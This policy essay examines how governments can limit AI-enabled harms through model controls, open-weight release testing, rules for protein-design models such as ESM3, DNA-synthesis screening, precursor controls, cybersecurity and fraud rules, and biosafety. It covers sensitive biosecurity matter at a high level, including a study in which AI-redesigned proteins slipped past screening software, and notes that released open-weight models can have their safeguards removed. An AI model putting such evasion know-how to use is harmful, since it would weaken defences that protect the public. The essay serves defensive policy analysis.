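Two other federal proposals differ sharply in how far they would restrict AI. In October 2026, Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it showed a court that a catastrophe was imminent. Outside evaluators would not need a licence, and the bill would override some state laws. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill already before Congress, and Anthropic promised to rewrite the wording on state laws. Requiring this proof would prevent a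 repeat of the June order in most circumstances, but catastrophes can rarely be proved in advance, so a court might have to wait too long to block a dangerous model.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced in September 2026, would outlaw AI far more capable than people, as well as systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pause the development of advanced AI. This would prevent future benefits as well as misuse, so it makes sense only to someone who expects the harm to be immense and later controls to fail. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the ban would criminalise AI that already exists.

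None of these bills has become law, and any that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will lapse. According to Uuk, Democrats won both chambers in November partly because voters were concerned about AI and data centres. The next Congress may therefore be more willing to regulate.

Britain has no equivalent law. On 30 November, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", an international agreement on human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. Britain will seek support for it during its 2027 G20 presidency. Burnham has indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill.

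### Open-weight models

Most of these tools depend on the developer still controlling the model. Once the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards. A blocking order has to come before the release because it cannot undo it afterwards. Testing before release is the most useful tool for open-weight models, and it has to be stricter than for closed models because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

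The argument for restricting these models is that nobody can recall them after release. A government that waits for proof of harm would therefore act too late, at least for the most serious harms.

Supporters of openness answer that when a release carries little marginal risk, banning it would remove its benefits and barely hinder attackers. They also argue that restriction concentrates power in the few companies that control the closed models. The June order strengthened this argument, because Anthropic's customers lost both models overnight. A hospital running an open-weight model on its own computers would have kept access to it.

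The case for openness is strong for a model that resembles many others, but much weaker for the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability. A sensible rule would require developers to test the most capable models with the safeguards off before publishing the weights, and to withhold the weights if the tests showed that a model could seriously help with biological weapons. Developers can also leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that users who remove the safeguards gain less ability to do harm.

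Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, open-source models are exempt from some documentation duties unless they pose systemic risk. A developer that publishes the weights of a model with systemic risk in the EU therefore already has the same duty to test it and reduce its risks as the developer of a closed one.

No country can enforce such a rule everywhere. A government can fine a company that does business on its territory, or forbid one based there to publish. It has little power over a foreign developer with no local customers, and none over copies people already have. If a country bans its own companies from releasing models with a certain ability, and the best foreign open-weight models are six months behind theirs, the ban gives defenders six months. A software company could fix many flaws in that time, but a health service could do much less to prepare for a new disease. The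 delay from national rules is therefore more useful against cyberattacks than against biological attacks. For biological attacks, governments would need an agreement that includes China and the United States. Both countries belong to the G20, where Britain plans to propose its compact.

### Specialised biology models

Even the EU's rules appear to miss some of the AI models most relevant to biology. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues, 2026) examines ESM3, a family of models that design proteins. A user supplies part of a protein's description, and the model fills in the rest. Anyone can download the smallest version, but the larger ones are available only through an interface that filters requests.

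Qureshi and colleagues judge that ESM3 could make four of the seven steps towards a biological attack easier. They call this judgement subjective and cite other researchers who think current biological tools are unlikely to add to the real risk.

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties only on models that count as general-purpose. Under its guidelines, the Commission looks mainly at whether a model was trained with more than 10^23 operations and whether it can generate language, or produce images or video from text. ESM3 took about 10^24 operations to train, but it works with proteins instead of human language. The guidelines also exclude models built for a narrow purpose, such as playing chess or modelling physical systems. As a result, a chatbot that can explain biology to a beginner may face strict duties even though a model that helps an expert design proteins faces almost none.

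The Commission can classify a model below the automatic threshold as a systemic risk, and the law's criteria for doing so mention biological sequences, but the model must be general-purpose. The wording of the Act is ambiguous, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means. The guidelines are not binding, so the Commission could revise them without a new law. California's threshold of 10^26 operations is about a hundred times too high to include ESM3.

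Lowering the computing thresholds would subject many harmless chatbots to regulation. A rule based on a model's biological abilities, or on the data it learned from, would be better targeted. It should also be lighter than the rules for the largest AI companies, since a university laboratory could not handle the same paperwork. Verified access would suit many biological models, because most of their users are scientists whose employers can vouch for them. But it would come too late for the smallest version of ESM3, which people can already run on their own computers.

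## Choosing controls outside the AI model

A person who designs a protein on his own computer has only a file. To produce the protein, he usually needs a company or a machine to make the DNA, and a government can regulate both. Such rules work whichever AI model he used, including an open-weight or foreign one, and even if he used none. Developers have to rebuild safeguards for every new model, but a check on DNA orders can stay in place with updates.

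DNA synthesis is the best-known example of a choke point, a step that few suppliers control and most attempts at a harm must pass through. A good choke point passes four tests:

- few suppliers control it, so inspectors can reach them all
- most routes to the harm need it
- checks cost lawful users little
- outsiders can verify that the checks work

Enriched uranium comes close to passing all four. Few countries make it, a nuclear bomb requires it or plutonium, almost no individual has a lawful use for it, and inspectors can measure how much a plant holds. Kitchen knives fail because many shops sell them and every household has a reason to own one.

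Even a good choke point prevents fewer attacks than it blocks, because some attackers switch to another method. Suppose checks on the sale of a chemical stop 60 people a year from using it in an attack. If 20 of them switch to another method, the checks prevent 40 attacks. The checks may also save lives in the other 20 attacks if the new method is less deadly.

### DNA-synthesis screening

Laboratories order synthetic DNA online for work on vaccines, medicines and crops. A supplier that screens orders compares each requested sequence with sequences from dangerous pathogens and toxins. It also checks who the customer is and whether they have a legitimate use for the DNA. If something looks wrong, it asks questions, refuses the order or tells the authorities. Some laboratories now own benchtop synthesisers, which make DNA on site, so newer rules cover these machines too.

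As of December 2026, no national law in the United States or Britain, and no EU law, requires every supplier to screen.

| Place | Status | Who must comply |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Policy issued in November 2026, in full force from October 2027 | Researchers with federal life-science funding, and suppliers who sell to them |
| California | Law signed in September 2026 | All suppliers and machine makers that produce or sell in the state |
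| European Union | Proposed in December 2025 | Suppliers and professional users, if the law passes |
| Britain | Guidance since 2024, with a law under consideration | Nobody is legally obliged |

The American policy replaces a 2024 framework that relied on suppliers' own declarations. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains that federally funded researchers will have to buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier must use screening software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also check customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and be ineligible for more for up to five years.

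Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy with reservations in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026). Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary screening to verification real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University noted that the policy applies only in the United States and does not cover machines already in use. She added that biologists can alter DNA in many ways without making it from scratch. DNA synthesis therefore only partly meets the test that most routes to the harm must depend on it.

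California's law covers privately funded buyers, whom the federal policy leaves out. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1864* (2026), a supplier or machine maker that breaks the law faces a fine of up to $5,000 a day, or about $1.8 million over a year. But the law requires companies to follow the 2024 version of the federal framework, and later versions apply only if the state legislature votes to adopt them. Screening has to keep up with AI, so a rule that can only be updated by a vote may become outdated.

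European health ministers first debated the EU proposal in June 2026, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council adopts position on European biotech directive*. In Britain, *UK screening guidance on synthetic nucleic acids for users and providers* (2024) sets out what the government's science department, DSIT, expects of suppliers and buyers. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reports that ministers are considering making screening compulsory. It also reports that one country can achieve little unless other centres of DNA production act too.

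Mandatory screening has unusually broad support. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI signed an open letter calling for it, according to FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). AI companies have an interest in a rule that puts the burden on another industry, but leaders of American companies that make synthetic DNA also signed. A supplier that screens voluntarily has to compete with others that skip the expense, and a law would end that disadvantage.

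### How much screening covers and costs

*Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 700 known suppliers worldwide, only a small fraction of which have screening that outsiders can identify. The fraction of DNA that is screened may be larger, because the largest suppliers already check orders and sell far more than the smallest, and some small suppliers may screen without saying so. Still, 700 is a lot of companies to inspect, and many are in countries whose governments have not yet considered screening.

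Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that funds work in this field, wants more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030. It also wants 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences correctly in realistic tests. As a rough illustration, if 80% of suppliers screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders, a dangerous order sent to a random supplier has a 72% chance of being caught. If the buyer can keep trying after a refusal, his chance of success within five orders is about 81%. If every supplier screened equally well, that chance would fall to about 41%.

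Repeated attempts are much riskier for the buyer if suppliers report suspicious orders. In the example with 80% coverage, 72% of buyers would trigger a report with their first order, and the police could investigate before the next one. Suppliers waste most of this information if they refuse an order without reporting it. The new American policy requires reports to federal authorities such as the FBI, and this reporting may matter as much as the screening.

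Screening is cheap for most lawful users. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) assumes that checking the customer behind a flagged order costs €100, and notes that some companies say they can do it for $20. RAND compared three policies for the EU:

| Policy | Estimated net benefit a year |
|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €193 million |
| Screening as a condition of EU research funding | €1.1 billion |
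| Screening required of all suppliers | €4.6 billion |

The mandatory policy does best partly because near-universal screening leaves careless or opportunistic buyers with few alternatives. RAND estimates that the policy would return €6 for every €1 spent. This implies a cost of about €0.9 billion a year, including losses from research that moves abroad or never happens. *Competitive Compliance* (Hovde, Weathers and Franz, 2026) cites a lower British estimate of £3.50 in benefits for every £1.

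Both estimates depend on how likely a catastrophe is and how much screening reduces that risk, and nobody can measure either directly. Hovde and colleagues favour a mandate, and Sentinel Bio helped fund RAND's work. The ranking of the three policies is more believable than the euro figures because it depends mainly on how many suppliers each policy covers.

Governments of large markets can also influence suppliers abroad. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that if foreign companies must screen to sell to Americans, many may do so without a treaty. The United States and the EU therefore have more influence over DNA suppliers than over foreign developers of open-weight models, who can reach users without selling them anything.

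### A weakness that researchers found and repaired

Screening software looks for sequences that resemble known dangers, so AI tools that redesign proteins could make it less reliable. In October 2025, Bruce Wittmann, Eric Horvitz and colleagues published a test of this in *Science*. Working mostly on computers at Microsoft, they used AI to redesign proteins of concern and found that some screening tools missed many of the new versions. Before publishing, they told the tools' makers and helped improve the software. The improved tools caught on average about 97% of the versions most likely to work. The researchers did not make the redesigned proteins, so they could not say how many would have been harmful.

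*The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Horvitz, 2026) reports a harder test of four updated tools. Two did well without further changes, and better than the American framework required, while the other two improved after an upgrade. This is good evidence that defenders can repair screening when friendly researchers find a fault before attackers do, but the researchers may not always find it first. Horvitz considers new screening methods urgent.

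Sentinel Bio staff Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026) write in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* that technical advances within the previous six months have forced them to change their strategy, and that screening could become less robust than they had hoped. They have started a second programme on other choke points, including automated laboratories, companies that do research for hire, and suppliers of live pathogens. An attacker who gets past one choke point may still have to get past another.

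### Ingredients for explosives and chemical weapons

Governments have controlled bomb ingredients for much longer than they have controlled synthetic DNA. An EU regulation that has applied since 2021 bars shops from selling certain chemicals to the general public above set concentrations and requires sellers to report suspicious purchases within 24 hours. RAND uses this system as a model for the national offices that would receive reports about DNA orders.

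Controls on these ingredients are less effective than controls on DNA. Farmers, cleaners and manufacturers buy the ingredients in bulk from thousands of sellers, and an attacker who cannot get them may use a gun, a knife or a vehicle. Authorities can also fail to act on reports of purchases. Before Anders Behring Breivik killed 77 people in Norway in July 2011, customs officers had given the security service a list of people who had bought chemicals from a foreign company. His name was on it, but nobody followed it up in time.

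Afghanistan was a hard test of whether such controls reduce attacks. In early 2010 its government banned a fertiliser that insurgents used in many of their home-made bombs. The American military counted about 15,000 bomb incidents that year and about 16,500 in 2011. Much of the fertiliser came from Pakistan, where it was still legal, and the bombers also turned to other chemicals. The fighting was intensifying, so there might have been more bombs without the ban, but it did not stop a well-organised group that could get supplies from across the border.

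Evidence from illegal drugs shows cause and effect more clearly. In 1995 American authorities shut down two companies that supplied much of the raw material for methamphetamine. Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia found in 2009 that the drug's price roughly tripled and related hospital admissions fell by about half. The price returned to its earlier level within four months, and most of the other gains disappeared within 18 months as producers found new sources. A lone bomber, without a drug producer's customers and steady profits, might give up after one failed purchase. Precursor controls therefore probably work best against amateurs, the group AI is most likely to enlarge.

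Chemical weapons have a stronger system of controls, because the Chemical Weapons Convention bans them almost everywhere and lets international inspectors visit chemical plants. In 2013 and 2014, inspectors oversaw the removal of about 1,300 tonnes of weapons and ingredients from Syria. International investigators later found that Syrian forces had switched to a common industrial chemical. The 2013 attack that prompted the removal had killed hundreds of people, and most of the attacks with the industrial chemical killed far fewer. But Syria had also kept some banned weapons, and an attack in 2017 killed more than 80 people. The controls did not end the attacks, but they reduced the harm even from a government, which is much harder to stop than a small group.

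### Cyberattack and fraud

Cyberattacks have no comparable choke point. An attacker needs a computer, an internet connection and software, all of which billions of people use lawfully. Governments therefore have to make millions of targets harder to attack.

One substitute for controls on the model is a deadline for fixing known software flaws. In 2021 the US government's cybersecurity agency ordered civilian federal agencies to fix flaws that attackers were already exploiting, usually within two weeks if the flaw was recent. Attackers in Britain have mostly exploited old weaknesses, which a similar duty on hospitals and water companies would address. The duty would achieve little without money for staff and new equipment, since a hospital cannot update a scanner whose maker no longer supports it.

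Rules for manufacturers leave less for victims to do. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires makers of software and connected devices to supply security updates, in most cases for at least five years. Under the law's timetable, makers have had to report actively exploited flaws since September 2026, and the main duties are due to apply from December 2027. Britain has banned easily guessed default passwords on consumer devices since April 2024.

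The software maker is the nearest thing to a choke point in cybersecurity because it can install fixes automatically for its users. If 10,000 schools use the same program and 30% install an important fix themselves within a week, 7,000 remain exposed. If the maker installs the fix automatically and 5% of schools switch this off, 500 remain exposed.

Automatic updates carry their own risk. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million computers, grounded flights and disrupted hospitals. Software makers can limit such damage by sending an update to a few customers first, but this leaves the other customers exposed for longer.

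Essential services need further rules, because some attacks will succeed anyway. The EU's NIS2 directive requires many energy, water, transport and health organisations to manage cyber risks and to warn the authorities within 24 hours of a significant incident. It exempts most small organisations, which spares them paperwork but leaves out many of those with the weakest defences. Small organisations need help more than legal duties, and Britain's cyber agency offers free warnings and a basic certificate called Cyber Essentials. The government says that organisations with the certificate's controls make 92% fewer insurance claims. Careful organisations are more likely to apply, so the certificate probably accounts for only part of the difference.

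Fraud has a better choke point than other cybercrime, since most swindlers need a payment system to collect the money. There are few banks, most already follow strict rules, and briefly delaying a payment does little harm to an honest customer. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who were tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000 per claim. The victim's bank and the swindler's bank split the cost, so both have a reason to stop suspicious payments. The rule works the same way whether a person or an AI model wrote the swindler's message. It does not cover cryptocurrency or transfers abroad, and some fraud will move to those channels.

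### Safer laboratories

Controls on DNA orders are meant to stop people who intend harm, but AI may also lead well-meaning people to attempt work they cannot do safely. GovAI's *A Biosafety Agenda for AI-Bio Governance* argues that governments have concentrated on deliberate attacks and should pay more attention to biosafety, the prevention of accidents and other unintended harm. Atlantic Council's *It's not just misuse* (2026) describes accidental releases as an already serious vulnerability.

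Accidents can happen in lawful research and in secret weapons programmes. In 1979 a leak from a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. GovAI expects AI to increase both the amount of advanced biological work and the number of people attempting it. Some will be hobbyists or poorly funded laboratories without safety staff. GovAI calls these "gray zone" actors because their intentions are harmless or unclear.

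Inexperienced newcomers can add risk out of proportion to their number. Suppose 1,000 laboratories each have a 1% chance of a serious accident in a year, for an average of ten accidents. If AI helps 500 new laboratories start similar work, and each has a 5% chance, they add an average of 25 more. A 50% increase in laboratories would therefore more than triple the average number of accidents.

GovAI proposes four measures to start with:

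- developers would require proof of good biosafety before giving a user access to a model's riskiest biological abilities
- a central registry would collect reports of accidents and near misses that involve AI
- insurers, investors and research funders would check safety standards
- automated laboratories would have to meet containment standards and stop for human review under set conditions

These measures would also hinder some attackers. A laboratory that tracks its dangerous material and trains its staff is more likely to notice a theft or an unapproved experiment. The fourth measure is especially timely because automated laboratories may remove the need for hands-on skill, which now holds beginners back.

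Most of these controls depend on people wanting something from an institution, such as a grant, insurance or access to a closed model. A hobbyist with an open-weight model and a spare room may want none of them. American policy has a similar limitation. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes the head of the National Institutes of Health on the policy's principles, which include holding researchers, institutions and funders accountable for reporting high-risk work. Someone outside those three groups is harder to reach, except through the companies that sell biological materials.

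### Adapting to abilities that spread

Choke points, secure products and safe laboratories are part of a broader strategy. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) call it adaptation, which means reducing the harm from an AI ability without changing who has it. They compare it to adapting to climate change, such as by building flood defences, which people need even while they cut emissions.

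Bernardi and colleagues argue that controls on AI models become less practical as training gets cheaper. To control a fixed level of ability, a government would have to supervise smaller and smaller companies and eventually individuals, which would be difficult and undesirable. It could instead supervise only the most advanced models, but then it would need another way to manage the risks from older abilities.

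"Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI" divides adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance makes a harmful use harder or riskier to attempt, defence makes the attempt less likely to succeed, and remedy limits the damage afterwards. Against an attack on a power grid, governments could agree to prosecute attackers across borders (avoidance), operators could fix flaws and share warnings (defence), and hospitals could keep backup generators while engineers practise restarting the grid (remedy). If a country spends only on defence, its backup generators may still be untested when a long power cut comes.

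The same division applies to biology. DNA screening is a form of avoidance, while vaccines and prepared hospitals limit the damage if screening fails. Gronvall wants more money for vaccines and hospitals, since they also help against natural epidemics. A government that doubts the forecasts still has a strong reason to fund them, because the spending would be useful even if no terrorist ever tried to use AI.

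Preparation might also discourage attacks, because an attacker who expects doctors to contain an outbreak quickly has less reason to start one. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) builds an American strategy on this idea, with chapters ranging from prevention and detection to tracing the attacker and recovery. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Owens, 2026) describes a separate RAND report that also treats public health as a deterrent, alongside limits on the most dangerous biological data. Those limits could slow research into new medicines. Deterrence is also more likely to influence a state or an organised group than a person who would settle for any harm at all.

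The main difficulty with adaptation is that it can be too slow. Governments took decades to act on smoking after its dangers were widely known, and Bernardi and colleagues accept that AI may create problems faster than institutions can respond. They offer their examples as ideas to evaluate and don't claim that each one works. Controls on models can give institutions some of the time they need, but this helps only if they use it to adapt.

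### Matching controls to threats

Each threat needs a different mix of controls on AI models and controls elsewhere. In this table, the controls on models work mainly for closed models, while the others work whichever model the attacker used.

| Threat | Best control on the AI model | Best control outside it | What neither reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contagious biological attack | Testing before release, with verified access to the riskiest abilities | Mandatory DNA screening with reports to the police, backed by outbreak preparation | State programmes with their own laboratories and suppliers |
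| Cyberattack | Verified access that gives defenders the strongest models first | Automatic updates and security rules for manufacturers | Old equipment that nobody can update |
| Fraud | Monitoring accounts for repeated scams | Payment delays and refunds that banks must fund | Payments outside the banking system |
| Chemical attack | Classifiers that block requests for help with weapons | Inspections and controls on ingredients | Governments that defy inspectors, and common chemicals with many lawful uses |
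| Attacks with guns and bombs | Human review of conversations about violent plans | Controls on explosives ingredients and firearms | Attackers who use everyday objects and tell nobody |
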